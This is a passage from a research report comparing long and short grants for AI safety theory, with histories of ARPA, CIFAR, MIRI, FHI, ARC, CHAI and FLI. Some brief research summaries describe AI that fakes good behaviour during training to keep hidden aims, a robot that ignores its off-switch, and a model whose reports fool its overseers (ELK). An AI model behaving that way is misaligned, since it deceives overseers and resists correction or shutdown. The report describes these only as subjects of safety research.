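where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 196, or about 200 people in each group. Three years at $100,000 a year would cost $300,000 per person and as much as $120 million in all, which is about 12% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

If the funder renewed only 45% of the short grants at each yearly review, close to the R01 rate, the short-grant group would cost about $33 million instead of $60 million, and the whole trial would cost about $93 million. The trial would cost far more if the benefits were smaller or successes were rarer.

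| Rise in the success rate to detect | People in each group | Greatest cost |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | About 200 | $120M |
| From 10% to 15% | About 680 | $410M |
| From 10% to 12% | About 3,840 | $2.3B |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,320 | $1.4B |

Detecting a two-point improvement would cost more than all AI safety funders together expect to give this year. Field-changing work is probably too rare to serve as the outcome, so the trial would have to count something more common, such as results that other researchers build on.

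Someone would have to judge those results, and experts can disagree widely about theory, as the reviews of MIRI's papers showed. Suppose the judges recognise 70% of the influential results and wrongly credit 5% of the researchers who have none. A true rise from 10% to 20% would then appear as one from 11.5% to 18%, and the trial would need about 460 people in each group. Judges should not know who had which grant, as in the Pioneer evaluation, and several of them should read each researcher's work.

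Finding 400 suitable people could be harder than finding the money. Coefficient and Manifund together made 460 grants in 2025, many of them to organisations or for experimental work. A trial limited to theorists would probably need to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field, who might respond differently to a long grant than people already working on alignment.

The funder would also have to choose whether the two groups should have the same number of people or the same amount of money. A trial with equal numbers would show what a longer grant does for a researcher. If the groups had equal money instead, the short-grant group could be much larger, and the trial would show which policy produces more influential results for the same budget. The Pioneer awards looked good on the first kind of comparison and worse on the second, so a funder would want to make this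 choice before the trial starts.

The trial could test a second feature with the same 400 people. Half the researchers in each group could promise deliverables and half could not promise any. Comparing all the long grants with all the short ones would measure the effect of length, and comparing all the researchers with and without deliverables would measure the effect of freedom. This works well if the two effects add up. If length helps only researchers who are free of deliverables, the trial would need many more people to show it.

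HHMI investigators began to outperform the prize winners only after four or five years, so a trial that began in 2027 might not produce results before 2031 or 2032. A funder could check after a year or two whether researchers had taken up new questions. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who had, the trial would need about 95 people in each group and would cost up to $57 million.

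## How funding shaped earlier AI research

Governments have funded AI research on very different terms. In the 1960s, an American military agency gave a few laboratories large sums with few instructions. For the next two decades, it asked for military uses, numerical targets and milestones. In 2004, a Canadian institute began supporting a small group that worked on neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on.

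### ARPA's laboratories in the 1960s

The United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In October 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of its computing office, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office*.

AI was a tiny field when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957. They had a room, two programmers, a secretary and a machine for punching cards. From 1963 ARPA funded Project MAC at MIT, which mainly worked on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. The project had received $25 million by 1970. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, "with few specific objectives", according to *Funding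 a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing.

ARPA's managers were usually academics on two-year postings. They chose whom to fund without outside peer review, needed approval from only two people above them, and could commit money for several years. They preferred teams to individuals. Living Internet's *IPTO* describes 13 groups with budgets 30 to 40 times the size of a normal research grant and complete discretion over how to spend them. In practice, these were close to long grants awarded to whole laboratories.

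Decisions could also be very fast. KubeDojo's online history *The Cold War Blank Check* says ARPA's director backed a $3 million commitment to Project MAC within days. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Licklider had helped develop the proposal and apparently reviewed it alone. He later left government and went on to direct the project. Most funders today would call that a conflict of interest, though Roland and Shiman found surprisingly little criticism of it.

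The laboratories' freedom had limits. After McCarthy moved to Stanford, he asked ARPA for his own time-sharing system. ARPA refused and instead paid for software on a machine that several groups could share.

Time-sharing was a clear success, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe had it. But Project MAC's second system, Multics, was so complicated that Bell Laboratories left the project in 1969, when a commercial product was still years away. Two Bell researchers then wrote Unix, a much simpler operating system that became far more popular. Unix used ideas that long-term funding had paid for, but the researchers developed it after they had stopped waiting for Multics.

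Some early AI research needed more time than an ordinary grant allows. Stanford's Dendral program, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, began in 1965 with money from NASA, and ARPA funded it later. After almost ten years, it rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of molecule. The National Research Council considers ARPA's long support critical because several goals took much longer to reach than expected.

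The choice of researchers could explain much of this record. Licklider backed MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Tech, where the field's founders worked. By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program that proved theorems, and by 1958 McCarthy had begun work on the programming language LISP, both before ARPA's computing office existed. Like the Howard Hughes investigators, these researchers were already doing exceptional work when their long-term funding began.

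### Military uses and numerical targets

ARPA's terms began to tighten in 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI its own budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny. In November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military support for basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Congress repealed it the following year, but the Defense Department kept its own stricter rules. Funding for the main AI laboratories hardly fell at first, but ARPA asked them for more interim reports and more tangible results.

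In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it, and Roberts recalled its chairman saying the task was impossible. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Reddy writes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system also had to make fewer than 10% "semantic errors", or mistakes about meaning.

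This was a long grant with exact deliverables. When it ended in 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. Nobody could tell for certain, because ARPA and the researchers had not worked out the details of the test at the start. Some of the agency's managers decided that the programme had failed, and it did not continue for a second five years. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had no impressive device to show for them.

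The programme had supported the method that later succeeded. Most of its researchers tried to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two students at Carnegie Mellon, took an approach far from the mainstream there, using the probability that one sound or word would follow another. Their system soon outperformed its rivals. The Bakers took the work to IBM and eventually to their own company. In 1997, 26 years after Roberts began, the company released a program for dictating in ordinary continuous speech.

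The numerical targets didn't prevent an unfashionable idea from succeeding, and a shared test may have helped it by showing that it worked better than the alternatives. The decision not to renew funding was a larger threat. Speech research survived because IBM and other companies continued it until the agency, by then renamed DARPA, began funding it on a large scale again in 1984. If a line of alignment theory with no commercial use lost its funding for eight years, companies might not continue it.

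For the new speech programme, DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance and held evaluations every year. The best techniques spread quickly to all the groups, but the National Research Council suggests this may have narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, applied similar pressure to the whole agency. He asked how each proposal's success would be measured and what its milestones and "mid-term exams" would be. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* reports that Stanford had to restructure one strong proposal completely to add milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, said that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget.

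Yet in the 1970s Robert Kahn, a manager at DARPA, and Vinton Cerf developed the basic rules for connecting separate computer networks, which became the foundation of the internet. Kahn had no trouble justifying his work to Heilmeier, whom he had known since graduate school, because radio and satellite networks had obvious military uses. The demand for practical results mainly hurt research whose use was hard to explain, and alignment theory is closer to such research than to Kahn's networks.

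A single review did much of the damage to AI research in Britain. The Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI to help it decide which funding requests to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described the result as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. In his report, published in 1973, he approved of factory automation and of computers as tools in psychology and neurology. He was much more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake, and especially harsh about robotics.

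Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?* that many people have since blamed the Lighthill report for a dramatic slowdown in AI research. But the council was already worried about costs and strongly guided Lighthill towards the findings it expected, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on Agar's work. If so, the council might have cut AI funding regardless of what Lighthill had read. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI was a far more serious attempt to judge a difficult field.

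The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is also uncertain. The Defense Department set up a panel that raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose work on a robot called Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision. However, Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

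### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA returned to AI with far more money in 1983, when it launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. In their history of the program, Roland and Shiman put its final cost at just over $1 billion.

The programme's founders disagreed in much the same way as AI safety funders do today. Kahn, by then head of the computing office, wanted to support a broad base of research and follow whatever worked. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for products with deadlines. Their plan included both ideas, but Cooper's three military applications came to dominate it: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-management system for the navy.

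DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before they reached their goals, but the navy got two useful planning systems. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their 1983 targets. Computer vision fell short, and so did expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. A program for planning military transport, added late, did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that its admirers said it had repaid everything the initiative spent on AI.

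Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn's approach was more realistic, and that in research this basic it is better to develop a wide range of capabilities and let others combine them. The programme also had problems besides its milestones. It went through at least eight management schemes, its leaders kept leaving, and its budget was cut in 1986 and 1987. Federal spending on basic AI research still rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, though spending on applied research grew faster.

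The planners also missed much of what mattered most. Kahn didn't foresee how important personal computers would become, and companies eventually spent far more on research for that market than DARPA's billion dollars. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support. Neural networks attracted some interest within the programme in the late 1980s, but that interest had faded by the time the money ran out in 1993.

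### Canada and neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks. He moved to Canada in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural networks, which Yann LeCun also joined.

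CIFAR lists renewals of its *Learning in Machines & Brains* program in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, five or six years apart. The program's budget is less clear. *AI in Canada*, an unsigned online history, puts it at about C$1 million a year, but published estimates go as high as C$10 million. Canadian academics could also win Discovery Grants from the national science funder, NSERC. These typically last five years and support a line of research rather than a single project.

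In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network, and the rest of the field soon took up the method. By 2017 Hinton was working for Google, and the Canadian and Ontario governments had promised C$90 million for the Vector Institute, a new AI centre in Toronto under his leadership, according to Design World's *Trudeau Looks to Make Canada ‘World Leader’ in AI Research* (2017). Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for 2018, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

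Hinton has said that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR, which is good evidence that the institute affected where he worked. But he had believed in neural networks long before 2004 and might well have continued working on them elsewhere, much as Capecchi persisted with gene targeting. The programme's clearer contribution was to bring scattered researchers together. A funder could do the same for alignment theorists fairly cheaply, whatever the length of their individual grants.

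This success didn't protect CIFAR from a change of government. In 2018 Ontario agreed to give the institute C$4 million a year for five years, but it paid only the first instalment and cancelled the rest in 2019 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019). The researchers had other sources of money.

### Successes, failures and computing power

The stories of ARPA and CIFAR, like Capecchi's, are famous because they ended well. CIFAR has also supported research on child brain development, quantum computing and the origins of life, and its earlier AI programme, from 1983, is much less famous.

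Expert systems show how patient funding can prolong a disappointing approach. They grew out of Dendral and had support from the 1960s into the 1990s. They found useful niches, but McCarthy warned that they were brittle, since a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. The Strategic Computing Initiative spent years trying to turn them into general-purpose reasoning software and failed. ARPA's early patience is partly responsible for these later disappointments if it is responsible for Dendral.

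A funder can afford many failures if each attempt is cheap. At C$1 million a year, the neural network programme would have cost C$8 million by 2012. Treating the two currencies as equal and ignoring inflation, the money spent on Strategic Computing could have supported 125 such groups for eight years. A single success on the scale of deep learning would have justified the total cost. At C$10 million a year per group, the same money would have supported only 12. In either case, the funder would have needed to find that many groups worth backing.

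Long-term funding also couldn't supply everything these ideas needed. It can sustain research until computers are fast enough, but it can't make faster computers arrive sooner. The winning network of 2012 learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on two graphics chips designed for video games. Neither the photographs nor the chips came from a grant to neural network researchers. The Bakers had their statistical method by 1975, but their program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence. They began building their dictation product only when they saw that desktop computers would soon be fast enough.

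Alignment theorists depend less on computing power than earlier neural network researchers did, so a long grant might meet more of their needs. But sceptics accepted neural networks after one won a public contest, and much alignment theory has no comparable test.

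## What long-funded AI safety groups have produced

Four groups have worked on AI safety for five years or more with wide freedom to choose their own questions: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Their records come from AI safety itself, so using them doesn't require assuming that lessons from biology or military computing carry over. But there is no comparison group of similar researchers on short grants, and some of the groups had secure funding more because their grants were repeatedly renewed than because they received a single long grant.

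### Logical induction at MIRI

MIRI's best-known theoretical result is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out in *Logical Induction* (2016). It addresses problems of logical uncertainty, such as how to bet on a distant digit of π.

The method treats beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a belief of 50%. Imaginary traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose a share in "this digit is a 7" sells for 30 cents, for one distant digit of π after another. A trader who sells a share each time pays out $1 about one time in ten, so the trader makes 20 cents a share on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The prices qualify as a logical inductor only if no fast trader whose possible losses are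 limited can make unlimited profits, so this price has to settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that sets such prices, and proved that many other good habits of reasoning follow from the same rule. For example, if one statement implies another, the market eventually gives the second at least as high a price as the first. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, and the proofs give little indication of how soon the prices become good.

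Other researchers have since built on logical induction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) moves from beliefs to choices, with a theory of rational decisions for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against traders of limited ability, and cites logical induction as a forerunner. Levine suggests that an AI agent could use logical induction to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before any proof is available. Researchers have also built on the FairBot theorem, whose authors included MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, adapted the theorem to programs that search only proofs of limited length, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked arguments of this kind by computer. All of this work is theory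 or early experiment, and none of it shows that logical induction has made an AI system in use any safer.

Logical induction is also weak evidence for long grants, because it appeared in September 2016, a year before the three-year Open Philanthropy grant that it helped MIRI win. MIRI's earlier donors may have shown some patience too, since they were not paying for specific outputs. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, said the organisation had never been the right choice for donors who wanted "a specific known product".

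### MIRI's private research and change of direction

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, hoping to find a way to build advanced AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep its research private by default because it feared that publishing would help others build dangerous systems sooner.

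MIRI's funding was now generous and loosely restricted. It had received a three-year grant of $3.75 million in 2017, and it received another $2.65 million over two years in 2019. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the 2019 grant as general support. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced $7.7 million over another two years. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Only the 2017 grant was long enough to count as a patient grant, but the three overlapped and gave MIRI more than four years of support.

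Eight months after the largest award, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the new line of research had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who led MIRI, said he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He couldn't say whether it failed because the team did the work badly, because the subject was too hard or because the theory was wrong. MIRI had also been moving too slowly for a field it believed had a deadline.

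MIRI made this decision to stop while it still had money for at least another year, and no funder forced it to. This counts against the worry that researchers with secure funding will never give up on a bad idea. The secrecy did more harm, because other theorists can't learn from a failure they haven't seen and donors can't tell a well-judged gamble from a poor one. The MIRI employee thought the research push had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. Another commenter asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew, and found too little information in the organisation's published outputs and budgets to judge it.

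MIRI's public work in those years did better. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of the explanations under consideration is exactly right. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, with MIRI's support, described how training could produce a system with its own aims, which might behave well during training to keep them. This became a standard concern in the field. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and led backdoor experiments on language models.

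MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or between $29 million and $36 million in total (MIRI, 2024). By the end of that period, its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was progressing far too slowly to prevent a disaster. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in a footnote because she thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer run, especially if it supported safety standards.

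In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or housing it as an independent group with its own restricted funds. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that dealing with this decision and then applying for grants and jobs had taken much of his research time that year. MIRI had received general support for years and expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, but this did not protect the theorists' jobs.

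Donors have since given MIRI even more. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from a public appeal (including matching funds), $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's (2025) plans for this period concern governance and public communication. A funder who wants long-term theory therefore can't rely on general support to get it, because the freedom that lets an organisation drop a failing idea also lets it stop working on theory.

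### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. The entrepreneur James Martin paid for its first three years, and it lasted almost 19 years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute by one of Bostrom's first recruits.

FHI had a broad mission but little unrestricted money at first. Its main early funding totaled about £4.4 million by 2016, roughly £400,000 a year. It had only three paid researchers besides the director when it took on a European project on the ethics of human enhancement. It produced the required deliverables while trying to protect time for its own questions. It later studied risk models for an insurance company. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg thinks some of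 them served the grants more than the mission, and Bostrom complained at the time that chasing academic funds was pulling the institute away from what mattered.

The Future of Humanity Institute's most influential work on AI, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, began as a chapter in a different book. Bostrom started writing about threats to human survival in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept expanding until it became a book of its own, published in 2014. It was a bestseller and made two ideas widely known. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The other is that systems with very different goals would probably seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. If a funder had held Bostrom to his original outline, he might have written a competent survey of disasters instead of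 this more important book.

FHI's staff also helped to start new fields. They surveyed AI researchers about AI's future, which is now common practice, and wrote early papers on how to interrupt a learning system safely. Allan Dafoe launched a programme on AI governance in 2017, which became the institute's largest team and left in 2021 to form the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Jan Leike spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Opinions may differ on how much credit FHI deserves for work its former staff did elsewhere.

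In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, after £1.6 million the year before. Sandberg describes this funding as generous and unrestricted. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. But much of the larger grant was never spent. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Researchers left as their contracts ran out, the faculty declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

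Ough heard several explanations for the closure. Former staff believed the faculty had set out to stifle them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, said it constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. In 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him during an investigation that ended in his favour. Bostrom says the university attributed the closure to a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email had played a part. Sandberg accepts that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Whichever account is right, a patient funder was not enough to keep FHI open, because the money had to pass through a less patient university.

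Despite its reputation for patience, FHI hired people for only two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, extended about 30% of the contracts. He defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual people in a university that could hardly ever dismiss anyone. He also concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. FHI combined long-term support for the group with an early review of each person in it.

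### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Its theory group has always been small and distinct from the team that tested AI models, which is now a separate organisation, METR. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work full time on the theory group's line of research.

The group's first major output, in December 2021, described an unsolved problem that Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The problem is how to make an AI system report information it represents internally. In their example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A person watching the video would see nothing wrong, but the system might represent the theft internally, because it has to model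 the vault to make its predictions.

The obvious approach is to train an additional part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases that people understand well enough to supply correct answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that translates the system's internal information into an answer, and one that predicts what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the translator's answer matters most and when nobody can supply the training data. A solution would have to make training favour the translator.

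Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. It received 197, none of which solved the problem, and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. That would fund a small research team for about a year. The contest was only possible because ARC's researchers had first turned a vague worry into a problem precise enough for outsiders to work on. Later in 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley took up the problem experimentally, searching language models for internal patterns that, like truth, take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that such a search can find patterns unrelated to truth.

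ARC turned to the more basic question of how to explain what a neural network does well enough to predict its behaviour without running it. The practical motive is to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. An explanation of how the model works might reveal the danger. In a talk on this research, *Low probability estimation*, a team member reported that methods using a model's internal structure could beat simple random testing. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for more work of this kind.

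Suppose an artificial neuron passes on positive numbers unchanged, turns negative ones into zero, and receives random numbers from a standard bell curve. Averaging its output over 100 inputs gives an answer near 0.4, with a typical error of about 0.06. A short calculation gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron. ARC conjectures that for any kind of network, there is a similar method of reasoning about its structure that is on average at least as accurate as random sampling.

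In *ARC progress update*, Neyman (2025) wrote that the team was making faster theoretical progress than at any time since he first joined in 2022. He attributed most of this to the more specific goal of beating random sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* then reached that goal for one class of simple, untrained networks with random connections. Its method estimates their average output without running them, and is more accurate than sampling if the networks are wide. The method is still far from working on a trained language model. ARC says it has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, so this area of alignment theory now has the kind of shared test that helped persuade sceptics of neural networks.

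Neyman was judging his own team, but his explanation matters for grant design. ARC's researchers had several years to look for the right question, and they sped up once they had a target that let them tell when they were wrong. The MIRI employee had also noticed that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than large or vague ones. A higher success rate doesn't make those projects more valuable, though, and ARC may not have been able to choose a good target in 2021.

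Christiano left ARC to work for the US government and returned to lead it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He is confident that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but he puts the chance that these explanations are practical to find at less than 50%. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance the team will know within 6 to 12 months. So an ambitious theoretical programme can have a short feedback cycle, though ARC took about four years to reach one.

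### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Of the four groups, CHAI had the clearest long-term funding. When Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, launched it in 2016, Open Philanthropy committed about $5.6 million over five years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy committed about $11.4 million over another five years. The money supported the centre as a whole rather than a single project, and much of the research came from doctoral students, who typically spend about five years on a degree.

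The centre's founding idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this into a mathematical game in which a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. A follow-up paper applied the idea to a machine that its user might want to switch off.

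Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its user. Acting immediately has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the action and waits for the user to decide, a well-informed user will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot does best by leaving the user in control. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which is still the best option if e is below about 44%. A robot that was already certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting.

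Ryan Carey, then working with MIRI, showed that the robot's incentive to accept shutdown in the off-switch game is fragile. If the designers give the robot a mistaken model of what the user might want, it can become confident in the wrong answer and ignore the switch. The game has remained a standard starting point for work on machines that accept correction, partly because its assumptions are clear enough to challenge.

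CHAI's students also did experiments with little connection to its founding idea. Adam Gleave and colleagues trained simulated players that won two-player games by confusing their opponents with strange movements, without learning to play well. Gleave later co-founded the safety laboratory FAR AI, where he and others used the same approach to beat a Go program much stronger than any human player. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Rohin Shah joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment. These careers may be the centre's largest contribution, but Berkeley attracts students who would probably have done well at any leading university.

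CHAI's grants were long and flexible, and its doctoral students had years of security, but the students still had to publish. CHAI is therefore not a test of research without deliverables. Its students steadily finished papers on varied questions, while MIRI's private programme committed several years to one idea.

### Comparing the four groups

The sums in the table measure different things. MIRI's is its spending over five years, CHAI's and FHI's are what funders promised, and ARC's is a guess based on one to ten people at $300,000 each for five years. FHI's total uses rough exchange rates.

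| Group | Years | Money | Results others built on | Directions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Full-time technical research from 2013; theory team left in 2024 | $29M–$36M in 2019–2023 | Logical induction, FairBot, the theory of learned aims | The 2017 research line; later, most technical research |
| FHI | 2005–2024 | About $30M, partly unspent | *Superintelligence*, surveys of AI researchers, AI governance | Human enhancement, insurance risk |
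| ARC, theory team | From 2021 | $1.5M–$15M | ELK, estimating rare failures | Direct attempts to solve ELK |
| CHAI | From 2016 | $17M in two five-year grants | Learning preferences from behaviour, the off-switch game | — |

CHAI has no entry in the last column because its students' projects end without any announcement from the centre.

All four groups produced ideas that other people used, and at least three changed direction on their own judgement. But their breakthroughs did not simply follow from long grants. Logical induction came before MIRI's first multi-year grant from Open Philanthropy. Hadfield-Menell and Russell published their game in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened. ARC described ELK in its first year, after Christiano had spent years on related questions elsewhere. Only *Superintelligence* clearly developed over a long period within the institution credited with it,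 and FHI then had a fraction of its later budget. Funders seem to have given long grants to people who had just shown what they could do, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did in biology.

The larger grants may still prove worthwhile. ARC's latest theorems have had only months to attract followers, compared with ten years for an idea from 2016. Early ideas in a new field may also be easier to find than later ones, whatever the funding terms.

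Influence is hard to count for other reasons too. Nobody can cite research that MIRI kept private. The 2015 paper that gave the field the term "corrigibility" had authors from both MIRI and FHI, so a count by group would include it twice. Ideas that are easy to discuss also get cited more. Many researchers cite the off-switch game, but those citations don't show that it made any company's AI easier to switch off. Conversely, a theorist's warning can persuade engineers to avoid a mistake without being mentioned in their papers.

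Even a perfect count would not show whether long grants work better than short ones. If equally talented groups had a 50% chance of producing an influential idea on short grants, all four would succeed about 6% of the time without long funding. At 80%, which is plausible for people this carefully chosen, all four would succeed 41% of the time. As with Capecchi and ARPA, any groups that produced nothing lasting are also harder to find.

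The four groups' records are also not independent of each other. Christiano co-authored the FairBot theorem, advised Open Philanthropy on its first grant to MIRI, and then founded ARC. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of MIRI, FHI and CHAI, so their records partly reflect one funder's preferences.

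## What short grants and milestone programmes in AI safety have produced

Short grants have gone to hundreds of people in AI safety, so they have a much larger record than the four long-funded groups. But nearly all the evaluations come from the funders or people they paid, and none compares recipients with similar researchers who had more time.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety, funded mostly by Elon Musk. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports about 300 applications, which requested roughly $100 million in total. Thirty-seven teams won a total of $6.5 million to $7 million, depending on the source.

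The Future of Life Institute (FLI) meant this as the first of several stages. According to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI would support the teams for up to three years and spend Musk's remaining $4 million on the areas that looked most promising.

Most of the projects ran for several years, but FLI issued the money as a series of one-year grants because of how its own funding was structured. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) concluded that true multi-year grants would have made it easier for researchers to plan, hire and get their universities' approval. Many three-year projects also had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had lowered the average grant to fund more teams, which worried some applicants.

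Open Philanthropy had contributed $1.2 million to the programme it was judging, and its main judge, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI to run the round. After a year and a half, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Of the 37 projects, Dewey thought four were especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had examined the projects in depth. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

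Open Philanthropy's money allowed FLI to fund about eight projects that had fallen below its cut-off. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If even the lowest-ranked winners mostly did well, more of the 300 applicants were probably worth funding. But grantees who depend on another yearly payment have a strong incentive to report good progress.

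Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe their existing work as safety research. A longer grant wouldn't prevent this and might fund more of it.

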